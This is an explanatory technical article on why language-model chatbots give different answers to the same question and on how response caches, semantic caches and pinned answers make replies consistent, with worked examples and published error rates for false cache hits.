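# Caching and Pinning Chatbot Answers So That Repeated Questions Get the Same Reply

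## Why does a chatbot answer the same question differently, and what does storing an answer change?

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a passage. The model generates every reply from scratch, so two people who type the same question may get different replies. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes the answer itself does, which matters more when the question is about a refund or a legal deadline.

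Operators can prevent this variation by storing answers and reusing them. A response cache stores complete answers, which the chatbot serves again without calling the model. A pinned answer is one that somebody has approved and fixed for a question, and the chatbot serves it in place of generated text. Simpler remedies, such as changing the model's settings, remove only part of the variation.

### How a model writes by sampling

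A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, describes the cycle that produces a reply. The model reads all the text so far, called the context, and scores every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats with the longer context.

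The formula contains a setting called temperature, written T. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

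| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for details | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The decoder picks each token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It divides that range into segments, one per token, each as wide as the token's probability, and chooses the token whose segment contains the number. At temperature 1, the system in the table would turn the customer down in about two of every hundred runs of the same request. Each answer is a random sample, so another run may produce a different one. Small differences also grow, because each token becomes part of the context for every later token.

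### Why temperature 0 does not end the variation

At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. The commercial services most developers use to reach a model still return different texts for the same input at this setting, although in theory the text should always be the same because no random number is involved.

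Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores are the result of enormous numbers of such additions. A common explanation for why their order changes between runs is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their shares of the work in an unpredictable sequence.

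*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, rejected this explanation as incomplete. Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results down to the last bit. However, the other traffic on the server differs between requests. To save time, a server gathers requests that arrive together into a batch, and its routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the last digits of the scores. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same mechanism, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that the last digits can decide which token wins when the top two are almost tied.

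In the article's test, Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but the texts diverged from there. After the engineers replaced the server's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some tuning.

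Rounding affects the answers to some questions more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes. The noise was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that answers seldom change when a question has a single well-known answer, and change more often when the model assigns similar probabilities to several answers.

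An operator who rents a model over the internet cannot install the repaired routines, and the provider may change the hardware or the model version. The chatbot may also add material to the question before the model sees it, such as retrieved documents or notes from earlier conversations. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the model then receives different input each time, even though the customer typed the same words.

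### How often the conclusion changes

Much of this variation is harmless rewording. The best-known test of whether the conclusion also changes comes from law. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge had dissented, which suggests that the cases were hard. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names. It was instructed to present both sides with equal strength. The researchers then asked each of three other models 20 times which party should win each case, using identical text, temperature 0 and other available settings chosen to minimise randomness. A question counted as unstable if even one of a model's 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest.

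Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 53 of the 500 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 252 (50.4%). The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 (28%), but some variation was to be expected because it runs at a fixed temperature of 1. The paper dates from January 2025, and the three main models date from late 2024, several generations ago.

These rates would overstate how often answers to everyday questions change, because the cases were near-ties. They had split real judges, and the summaries evened out the arguments further. The definition of instability is also strict, since a 19-to-1 split counts as much as a 10-to-10 split, and a disproportionate number of GPT-4o's and Gemini's questions fell just short of unanimity. Still, a reader could not have spotted the flips by looking for faulty reasoning. A legal expert who compared opposing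 answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. An operator also could not have predicted the unstable questions from the questions alone, because most of the instability was particular to one model. Only 24 questions were unstable in all three models, about twice as many as coincidence would give.

*Place Matters* (2025) used the same three model versions on other legal questions, also at temperature 0, and found in early testing that responses to identical queries often varied. Nobody seems to have repeated the 500-question test on newer models. The nearest later work in law is a study of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, summarised by its author in *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025). The study ran each task 1,000 times under settings meant to maximise consistency.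 Answers to multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge were 97 to 100% consistent, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 61% for complex legal analysis and below 26% for complex research tasks. Answers had to match in reasoning as well as outcome, a stricter standard than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, so comparing the two sets of figures cannot show whether models had become more consistent.

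Results from 2026 suggest that answers vary less when the task is narrow. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a contract and a statement and asked whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Over twelve identical requests, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on all 30 test questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 24. *TESSA* (2026), an evaluation of an advice tool for the EU's AI Act, ran 100 compliance scenarios three times each and rated ordinary ChatGPT stable on 98. However, three runs are too few to rule out occasional variation. If a model gives a different answer one time in twenty, three runs will all agree about 86% of the time, and even twenty runs will miss the different answer about 36% of the time.

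Repeated runs can still disagree when the set of decisions is larger. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records for relevance twice under nominally identical conditions. The number of records it kept hardly changed, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records (8.3%). Individual decisions matter most for a chatbot because each customer sees only one answer.

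### Why a fixed seed does not settle it

Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model will write the same text, token by token, if the seed, the context and the numerical conditions all match, even at a high temperature. A paraphrase changes the context, so the model computes different probabilities, which shifts each token's stretch of the line from 0 to 1. The same random number can then fall on a different token, and the two answers diverge from there.

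Changes around a question can affect the answer even when the question stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 kept to one answer on 29 of 30 target questions, but on only 23 when Zhang and colleagues varied which other statements it was shown and which answers it had to return. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which covers how models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal language, also advises caution because models are sensitive to the form of the prompt.

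### Two ways of storing an answer

Suppose a customer asks an online shoe shop's chatbot on Monday, "Can I return shoes I have worn once?", and the model writes that the shop takes back lightly worn shoes within 30 days. On Tuesday another customer asks the same thing, and the model writes that worn shoes cannot be returned.

With a response cache, Monday's question is a miss because the cache holds no answer yet, so the question goes to the model and the chatbot keeps a copy of the reply. Tuesday's question is a hit, and the second customer receives Monday's text without the model being used. An exact-match cache reuses an answer only when the stored key is identical, whereas a semantic cache also accepts a question that is close enough in meaning. With pinning, the shop's returns manager checks the policy, approves one answer and fixes it to the question before either customer arrives.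 Pinning takes somebody's time for every question. A cache fills automatically, but it stores whatever the model wrote first, so if Monday's answer was wrong, Tuesday's customer gets the wrong answer too.

A cache hit returns the stored answer regardless of the model's temperature, the load on the server or whether the provider has replaced the model overnight. The model itself still varies as much as before, but the cache hides the variation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a small check in which a language model called Luna graded 82 items, then graded them again with the response cache bypassed. The two runs agreed on 71 items. Had the cache answered the second round, the runs would have agreed on all 82, and the researchers would have learned nothing about the model from the comparison.

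Developers also talk about pinning a model, which means staying with one fixed version of it, but a pinned model's answers can still vary. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot replies at temperature 0, ten times for each of 50 prompts. For 10 of the prompts, its verdicts varied across the ten runs.

### Prompt caching is something else

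Several model providers offer prompt caching, or prefix caching, which stores a model's intermediate work on a prompt rather than its answers. When a model processes a prompt, it computes results known as keys and values for each token. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can keep these results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. A prompt that starts "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse work done for "The quick brown fox jumps", but one that starts "A quick brown fox" cannot. The first token of the reply arrives sooner, but the model still samples the whole reply anew, so a repeated question can get a different answer. Gu and colleagues detected prompt caching at 8 of the 17 providers they audited in September and October 2024.

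In exact arithmetic, reusing the stored results leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but with rounding, the order of the additions can slightly change the result. Thinking Machines describe serving software that adds up the stored tokens and the new tokens separately, in blocks of, say, 32. With 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones, that makes five blocks instead of the four needed for 128 tokens processed together. This changes the order of the additions, so prompt caching in such software can be a small source of different answers at temperature 0.

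## How does a cache decide that a question has been asked before?

An exact-match cache compares fingerprints of requests, so even a small change in wording usually causes a miss. A semantic cache compares numerical descriptions of what the questions mean. It recognizes many rewordings, but it sometimes also matches a question that only resembles the stored one. Several cloud services now offer both.

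### An exact-match lookup, step by step

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop types "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" The cache software may first normalise the text, which means removing differences that should not affect the answer. It can delete stray spaces or turn capitals into small letters. *InstCache* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes lowercasing as common practice in caching systems. Lowercasing occasionally merges words with different meanings, such as "US" and "us".

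Next, the software joins the text to other information that could change the answer, such as the name of the model, and runs the result through a hash function to produce the cache key. SHA-256, a common choice, turns an input of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same input always gives the same key, but one extra comma gives a completely different one.

The software then looks for the key in its table of stored answers. The lookup takes about the same time whether the table holds a hundred answers or a million. A match counts as a hit only if the entry has not expired. After a miss, the software stores the model's reply under that key.

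Apache APISIX's *ai-cache*, the manual for a caching add-on to an open-source gateway (software that passes requests from an application to a model provider), explains that a reply sent piece by piece enters the cache only once it is complete. This keeps out half-finished replies, but if two customers ask the same question within a few seconds of each other, the second request can arrive before the first reply is cached. Both requests are then misses, and the two answers can differ.

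### What belongs in the key

The question alone makes a poor key, because the right answer also depends on things the customer did not type. A fuller key for the shoe shop might contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | can i return shoes i have worn once? | Different questions get the same answer |
| Model version | The version released on 1 September | After an upgrade, customers still get the old model's answers |
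| System instructions (the operator's standing orders to the model) | "Always mention that sale items are final" | Answers stored before the shop added this order still leave out the exception |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 300 tokens | A request for a full explanation gets an answer cut to 50 tokens for a phone screen |
| Reply language | English | A customer who types in English but has asked for Spanish replies gets English |
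| Customer account | "Any customer" | Harmless here, but "Where is my order?" returns somebody else's order |
| Version of the source documents | Returns policy of 1 October | The chatbot still promises 30 days after the shop has cut the period to 14 |

The developer site Barking Iguana warns that providers often let developers request a model by a general name and can point that name to a newer version without notice. If the key's model field contains the general name, the key stays the same when that happens, so the cache keeps returning the old answers.

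Each extra field in the key also divides the cache into smaller compartments, so fewer customers share a stored answer. If the shop put the account number into the key for its returns question, each customer would get a separately generated answer, and customers who asked on Monday and Tuesday could again read opposite rules. The account number belongs in the key only when the answer depends on the account.

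Cloudflare's *Caching* describes the exact-match cache in AI Gateway, a commercial service from a company that runs a large network for delivering websites. The cache is off by default. Its standard key is a SHA-256 hash of the provider, the address of the service at that provider, the model, the login credential and the entire body of the request. The body normally carries the system instructions, the settings and the conversation so far, so the standard key covers much of the table automatically. The key is also so strict that a customer who types "hello" before asking about worn shoes will not match one who asks straight away.

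The standard key can stay the same even when something relevant to the answer has changed. A new returns policy changes the key if the chatbot pastes the policy into the request, but not if the model fetches it afterwards. The login credential usually doesn't separate customers either, because it belongs to the operator and is the same for everyone who uses the chatbot.

An operator can replace the standard key with a custom one. Cloudflare then serves the same stored answer to every request with that key, even if the questions differ. This lets the shop group wordings it knows are equivalent, but makes the shop responsible for grouping them correctly.

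### Matching by meaning

Exact matching fails when people word the same question differently. *Overview of semantic caching*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of an office help desk that receives "How do I install the VPN app on my laptop?" and "Steps to get VPN working on my computer". An exact-match cache treats these as two questions. AWS considers them equivalent, which is mostly reasonable, although someone who has already installed the app and can't connect might also type the second one.

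A semantic cache starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model produces the embedding and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. GPTCache, an open-source system that Fu Bang presented in 2023, made this approach widely known. As Zou and colleagues describe it, GPTCache stores each question in a database with its embedding and its answer. When a new question arrives, GPTCache computes its embedding, searches for the most similar stored question, and reuses that question's answer if the two are similar enough. Current commercial products work in much the same way.

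The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ²)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their vector lengths. The result is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026), a study of how such caches should manage their contents, mentions straight-line distance as an alternative. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so both measures rank the stored questions in the same order.

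Comparing a new question with every stored one would be slow in a large cache, so many systems use an index called HNSW, which links each embedding to some of its neighbours. The search follows these links to embeddings ever closer to the new question's and skips most of the rest. It can miss the best match, so a question that the cache could have answered sometimes goes to the model. *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache* states that AWS's search finds at least 95% of the true nearest neighbours.

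The last step is the threshold rule, which Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues (2025) set out formally in *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models*. The cache compares s, the highest similarity between the new question and any stored question, with t, the similarity threshold. If s is greater than t, the cache serves the closest stored question's answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one.

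### Three wordings and two thresholds

Real embeddings contain a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" is in the cache with the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. Three new questions arrive, with invented embeddings. The first is (8, 15), which has length 17, so its score is (3×8 + 4×15) / (5×17) = 84/85, or 0.988. The same sum for the other two completes the table:

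| New question | Embedding | Score | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return shoes that I wore one time? | (8, 15) | 0.988 | Hit | Hit |
| What is your policy on lightly worn shoes? | (15, 8) | 0.906 | Miss | Hit |
| Do you repair worn shoes? | (12, 5) | 0.862 | Miss | Miss |

With a threshold of 0.90, the second customer gets the stored answer. With a threshold of 0.95, the model writes a new answer, which might contradict the first, and the software stores both under different wordings of the same question. A later customer gets the answer stored with the wording closest to their own, so the reply again depends on phrasing. A strict threshold therefore helps keep customers from getting answers to other questions, but it makes inconsistent replies more likely.

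Real scores don't always separate matching questions from different ones this clearly. In an example from Apache APISIX's manual, the cache holds an answer to "What is Apache APISIX?" and receives the question "Can you explain what Apache APISIX is?" The pair scores 0.9487, which is a hit at the example's threshold of 0.92 but would be a miss at the product's default of 0.95. *SemanticALLI* (Chillara, Kline and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 0.96 for "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel". These requests need different answers because DDA and GA4 credit revenue to advertising in incompatible ways.

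The two scores come from different embedding models, so they are not quite on the same scale, and it would be unwise to copy a threshold from one system to another without testing it. Besides the score, Chillara and colleagues' system checks whether the key terms of the two requests agree, and it rejects the DDA and GA4 pair because their key terms differ.

Iyengar and colleagues recommend varying the similarity threshold. They would set it higher for requests for computer code, where small details matter, than for ordinary text, and lower it when the model is expensive, slow or hard to reach. The reasoning about code is sound, but the second recommendation is harder to defend in a chatbot that gives advice. Lowering the threshold at busy times makes customers more likely to receive an answer to a different question, because heavy demand doesn't make their question any more similar to the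 ones in the cache.

### What cloud services offer

Some services use the two kinds of cache in sequence. Apache APISIX checks for an exact match first. If it finds none and the operator has turned on semantic matching, it then compares embeddings. Alibaba Cloud's *Cache* (2025) describes a gateway that combines both kinds. Cloudflare offers exact matching in its AI Gateway and similarity-based caching in a separate product, AI Search.

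Vendors also express thresholds differently. Azure API Management, Microsoft's service for controlling traffic to other software, uses a score for which lower values are stricter. Microsoft's documentation recommends starting at 0.05 and says that values above 0.2 may cause mismatches. If this score is 1 minus the cosine similarity, those values correspond to similarities of 0.95 and 0.80. The sample code that AWS published for its own service uses 0.80 by default, which would be the point where Microsoft's warning begins. The embedding models may differ, so AWS's setting is not necessarily too loose, but an operator who adopts it should check the results. Microsoft also warns that semantic caching can return answers that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe" for the request.

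A semantic cache still needs the fields from the shoe shop's key, but not all of them should go into the embedding. An account number or a policy date has to match exactly, and a 0.95 similarity between two account numbers is meaningless. Microsoft therefore lets operators divide the cache by user or by group, so that the cache compares questions only within each division. Apache APISIX has comparable settings, and AWS's *Best practices* recommends filters such as product or region. AWS's sample code, however, searches one shared collection by the text of the question alone, so a team that copied it unchanged would not include the model version, language or customer in its lookup.

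Apache APISIX leaves system instructions out of the embedding by default, and Microsoft recommends doing the same. The likely reason is that a long block of instructions shared by every request would make unrelated questions look alike. An operator who leaves them out needs another way to separate answers written under different instructions. Apache APISIX partly does this by giving each route, a configured path through the gateway, its own cache.

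### How often do questions repeat?

Word-for-word repetition is rare in public records of general chat. Zou and colleagues examined the opening messages in WildChat, which contains one million conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT over about a year. They removed messages such as "hello" that drew very short replies, along with identical messages from the same internet address. Of the remaining messages, 3.7% were repeats. In a separate test, they filled a cache with 80% of the messages and found that it already contained 3.6% of the rest, ignoring differences in capitals. The filtering probably makes both figures lower than they would be in live traffic, where a cache would also serve people who ask the same thing twice.

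The same team raised the share to 8.2% while still requiring an exact match. They trained a small language model on past questions, used it to list the questions people were most likely to type, and proposed storing answers to these in advance. Exact matching then also works for some questions that nobody has asked before.

More messages count as repeats when the comparison allows slight differences in spelling and wording. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) used such a comparison on 7,327 messages to Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, and classed about 9% as duplicates.

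Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* later used embeddings to find similar messages in 355,575 of the site's comparisons from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about a quarter of messages were similar to one from an earlier day. That overstates what a careful semantic cache could reuse, because Arena counted two messages as duplicates at a similarity of 0.7, while Apache APISIX's example sets the threshold at 0.92 with the same embedding model. Many of the repeats were also greetings or popular trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". But the daily figure leaves out repeats within the same day, which a cache would catch.

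Chatbot Arena attracts people who want to test models, so its traffic may not resemble that of a shop or a help desk. SemanticALLI, part of a marketing tool that builds dashboards (pages of charts) from typed requests, is closer to ordinary business use. Chillara and colleagues put 1,000 real requests in chronological order and tested the last 500 against a cache that started with the first 500. They added the result of each miss to the cache. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no exact hits, 194 semantic hits (about 39%) and 306 misses.

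The evaluation did not check whether the results reused in those 194 hits fitted the new requests, so it does not show how many of the matches were right. The share of hits might have been higher in a cache common to all clients, but the company keeps a separate one for each client and data source because clients can use the same term for different things.

The share of questions caught by semantic matching can also be much smaller. *KGCache* (2026) tested a cache that stores background facts retrieved for a question, rather than finished answers, on two standard question sets. No wording occurs twice in these sets, so exact matching found nothing, and semantic matching caught at most 8.2% of questions.

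AWS publishes far higher figures. Its *Impact and benchmarks* reports hit rates of 23.5% at a threshold of 0.99, 56.0% at 0.95, 74.5% at 0.90 and 90.3% at 0.75. However, the 63,796 test queries included paraphrases of one another, so these rates measure how well the cache recognises paraphrases and can't be used to predict how often customers will repeat each other. AWS's *Best practices* page gives a hit rate of about 25% at 0.95, less than half the benchmark result.

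None of these records comes from a customer-service chatbot, where repetition should be more common because customers ask about the same few products and rules. Judging by web search, shorter and narrower questions probably repeat more. Zou and colleagues cite older research in which most searches had fewer than five words and repetition was frequent.

SemanticALLI also suggests a way to get exact matches from varied wording. Its first stage turns each request into a fixed form that lists the figures, categories and filters needed, and its second stage produces the charts from that form. The second stage looked for a stored result 4,841 times and found an exact match 4,023 times, or 83%. This high rate is partly due to how dashboards work, since each request led to almost ten lookups and many charts follow the same template.

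A shop could try something similar by reducing a question to a few labels, such as "return, shoes, worn once", and using these as the key. Barking Iguana calls such keys "strict but brittle". They match only if the software extracts the right labels, and the comparison ignores any detail without a label, such as whether the shoes were on sale.

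## How often does a semantic cache answer a different question from the one asked?

In published tests, the share of a semantic cache's hits that returned the answer to a different question ranged from about 4% in some tests to nearly all in others. Most of this variation comes from differences in the threshold and the choice of questions. All the figures come from test sets or records of general chat, so they show what causes the errors but can't be used to predict the error rate of a particular shop's chatbot.

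A cache can also make the opposite error, sending the model a question whose answer is already stored. *MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls this a false miss, and calls it a true miss when the question is new. A hit is true if the stored answer was given to a question with the same meaning as the new one, and false otherwise. The hit rate counts both kinds of hit, so a high hit rate can simply mean that the cache matches almost anything.

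### The banking study

InfoQ, a news site for software developers, published a team's account of building a semantic cache to answer common banking questions. The early version gave customers confident wrong answers. It gave someone who wrote "I don't want this card anymore" instructions for closing an investment account, and told someone looking for a cash machine how to check a loan balance.

To find the cause, the team took 100 frequently asked questions (FAQs) from banks' websites and prepared ten wordings of each, for a total of 1,000 test questions. One FAQ was about cancelling a payment through Zelle, a US service for sending money between bank accounts. Its wordings included "can i take back money i zelled to someone", "cancel zelle?" and a version full of spelling mistakes. The team ran the questions through seven embedding models in four experiments. The table shows the range of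 wrong answers across all seven models and the details for instructor-large, which had the fewest errors by the end.

| Experiment | Wrong answers, all seven models | Hits, instructor-large | Wrong answers, instructor-large | Wrong share of its hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty cache, threshold 0.7 | 19.3–99.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 2. Empty cache, threshold tuned for each model | 13.4–27.2% | 63.7% | 14.1% | 22.1% |
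| 3. Tuned thresholds, answers loaded in advance | 5.8–18.3% | 79.5% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| 4. As 3, but without unclear questions in the cache | 3.8–9.2% | 77.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% |

InfoQ reports wrong answers as a share of all 1,000 questions, including those that the cache passed on to the model. The last column gives them as a share of cache hits instead. In the final experiment, instructor-large served 776 stored answers, 38 of them wrong. That is 3.8% of all questions but 4.9% of hits, and the second figure is the relevant one for a customer who has received a stored answer.

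The 99% in the first experiment arose because the cache held only one answer. The cache started empty and stored a question only after a miss, and only one of the 1,000 questions missed. That must have been the first one, so the other 999 all got its answer. Nine of those were rewordings of the first question, which accounts for the 0.9% of right answers. The embedding model scored every later question at least 0.7 against the first, so they all passed the threshold.

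Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, had the same problem when they reused one embedding model's threshold of 0.55 with another model. Under the second model, randomly paired questions had an average similarity of 0.69 to 0.76, and the hit rate was exactly 100%. Part of the fall from 99% to 3.8% that InfoQ emphasises therefore came from fixing an unusable threshold. Starting from the tuned threshold, instructor-large's wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 3.8%.

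Most of that second improvement came from loading answers in advance. The team filled the cache with the 100 FAQs and their approved answers, along with 300 decoys that resembled an FAQ but needed a different answer, such as "how do I reverse a completed wire transfer". In a nearly empty cache, the closest stored question may be about something else. An early false hit also leads to later ones, because a question that hits is never added to the cache, so the next wording of it again has no suitable match.

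In the fourth experiment, the team also kept very short, vague or misspelt questions out of the cache, because a stored "cancel?" can match a question about cancelling anything. With Instructor-large, the rate of wrong answers fell by another two percentage points, while right answers stayed at about 74% of all questions.

The final 4.9% is probably lower than a bank would see in practice. Every test question in the last two experiments had its answer in the cache. Real customers also ask questions that no FAQ covers, and any hit on those is false. On the other hand, a few test questions were too vague for anyone to interpret, such as "I need to stop something I did", which the team meant as a question about Zelle.

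A false hit also tends to recur, because everyone who types that wording gets the same wrong answer as long as the cache stays the same.

### Which questions a cache confuses

The table lists some real mismatches from InfoQ and some that Zou and colleagues found when they ran GPTCache on messages from WildChat. The first column gives the detail that the cache failed to account for.

| What differs | New question | Stored question | Source |
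|---|---|---|---|
| The person or thing | "what is alan turing's views on consciousness?" | "what were hugh everett's views on consciousness?" | Zou and colleagues |
| What the user wants | "Can I skip my loan payment this month" | "What happens if I miss a loan payment" | InfoQ |
| What the user wants | A request for the outline of a blog post | A request for the finished post on the same topic | Zou and colleagues |
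| A qualifier | "How do I buy stocks after hours?" | "How do I buy stocks" | InfoQ |
| A qualifier | "create a calculator by using python and then javascript" | "create a python code for calculator" | Zou and colleagues |

Swapped entities are the simplest case. The two questions about consciousness differ only in the name. InfoQ's team saw the same confusion between credit cards and debit cards.

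In the loan example, the customer wants permission to skip a payment, but the stored answer describes the consequences of missing one. The two questions share so many words that their embeddings are close together.

Lost qualifiers are probably the hardest errors for a customer to notice, because the answer is on the right topic and may be correct for the general case. If someone asks the shoe shop about returning worn shoes bought in the sale and gets the rule for worn shoes in general, nothing in the reply reveals the mistake. According to InfoQ, qualifiers get lost because an embedding averages over the whole sentence, so a phrase such as "after hours" has little influence on it. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) also describes how an added condition can change the answer while barely changing the embedding.

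Some errors fit none of these groups. Zou and colleagues list a question about the meaning of "kinky date" that matched "what's the date today?", apparently because both contain "date", which has two senses.

A higher threshold removes some of these errors, but it cannot remove them all without losing good matches. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026), which describes a system for asking questions about company data, reports that questions with different meanings often had a similarity above 0.95. They might differ only in region, in time period, or in whether the user wanted to look up one figure or compare several.

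Its test contained 54 paraphrases that should have been hits and 146 questions that should not have been. All 146 scored above the system's threshold, while 7 of the 54 paraphrases scored below it. Any threshold low enough to accept those 7 would also have accepted all 146. The system avoided false hits in this test only because it ran further checks after comparing embeddings.

### One cache, several error rates

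Gill and colleagues tested their own cache, MeanCache, against GPTCache. MeanCache runs on each user's device and uses an embedding model trained on questions from many users. They stored 1,000 questions in each cache and then sent 1,000 new ones, of which 300 repeated a stored question and 700 were unique. They report the false hits directly, and the other counts can be calculated from their accuracy figures to within a question or two.

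| | GPTCache | MeanCache |
|---|---|---|
| True hits | 255 | 234 |
| False hits | 233 | 89 |
| False misses | 45 | 66 |
| True misses | 467 | 611 |
| False hits as a share of all questions | 23.3% | 8.9% |
| False hits as a share of unique questions | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| False hits as a share of hits | 47.7% | 27.6% |

MeanCache's result could be reported as 8.9%, 12.7% or 27.6%, depending on the denominator. InfoQ's method of counting would give 8.9%, but a customer who received a stored answer would still have a 27.6% chance of reading the answer to a different question.

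The test setup favoured MeanCache. Its embedding model had trained on questions from the same collection as the test questions, and the researchers had tuned its similarity threshold to 0.83, while GPTCache ran at its recommended 0.7. In a separate test, Gill and colleagues found that tuning MeanCache's threshold raised the share of correct hits by 16% compared with 0.7, so much of MeanCache's advantage over GPTCache may come from the threshold.

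The wrong share of hits also depends on how often customers repeat each other. Let r be the share of incoming questions that repeat a stored one, h the share of those repeats that the cache answers correctly, and f the share of other questions that it wrongly matches. If repeats never match the wrong stored question, then

wrong share of hits = (1 − r)f / (rh + (1 − r)f)

For MeanCache, h was 0.78 and f was 0.127. With r at 0.3, as in the test, the formula gives the 27.6% in the table. At the same threshold, the cache would be wrong in 14% of its hits if half of the questions were repeats, and in 59% if only one in ten were. An operator whose customers seldom repeat each other's questions therefore gets fewer useful hits and can trust any given hit less.

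Two other tests are at the ends of this range. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), none of the 10,000 synthetic prompts repeated another, and every hit that GPTCache produced was wrong. In InfoQ's last two experiments, every question had a match in the cache. In the errors that remained, the cache held the right answer but served a different one, a kind of error that the formula leaves out.

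Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate, but it usually also raises the share of hits that are false. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for nine embedding models in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*. The work comes largely from Redis, a database company that develops its own semantic cache. The researchers varied the threshold across its full range and averaged the share of hits that were correct over every hit rate from 0 to 100%.

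Even a perfect cache can't score 1 on this measure. If a share p of the questions has a match, all hits can be correct until the hit rate reaches p. Beyond that point every extra hit is false, and at a hit rate of c only p/c of the hits are correct. The best possible average is therefore

p + ∫ₚ¹ (p/c) dc = p(1 − ln p)

which is about 0.81 for the 45% of test questions that had a match. The best of the nine models, which Redis had trained specifically for caching, scored 0.445. The test is harsh, since it accepts only one particular stored question as the right match for each new one, even if another would have served equally well. Still, the gap suggests that false hits are common in the range of hit rates that would save an operator much money.

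### Why the results disagree

Zou and colleagues tested GPTCache on English messages from real conversations in WildChat, which makes their test more demanding than most. They asked DeepSeek V3, a large language model, whether the two questions in each match would have similar answers. At a threshold of 0.90, 22.0% of messages were hits, and DeepSeek V3 judged 29.9% of those hits to be mismatches. At 0.95, the hit rate fell to 17.7%, but the share of hits judged to be mismatches rose to 33.6%.

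Zou and colleagues do not explain why a stricter threshold didn't make hits more reliable. Kulkarni and colleagues found a possible reason in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena and a related site. They ranked matched pairs of questions by similarity and had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge whether the answer to one would fully answer the other. Even in the most similar tenth, where the typical similarity was about 0.95, the judge accepted only 8.9% of pairs. Many of these messages shared a long block of standard instructions and differed only in a short piece of text, so their embeddings were nearly identical.

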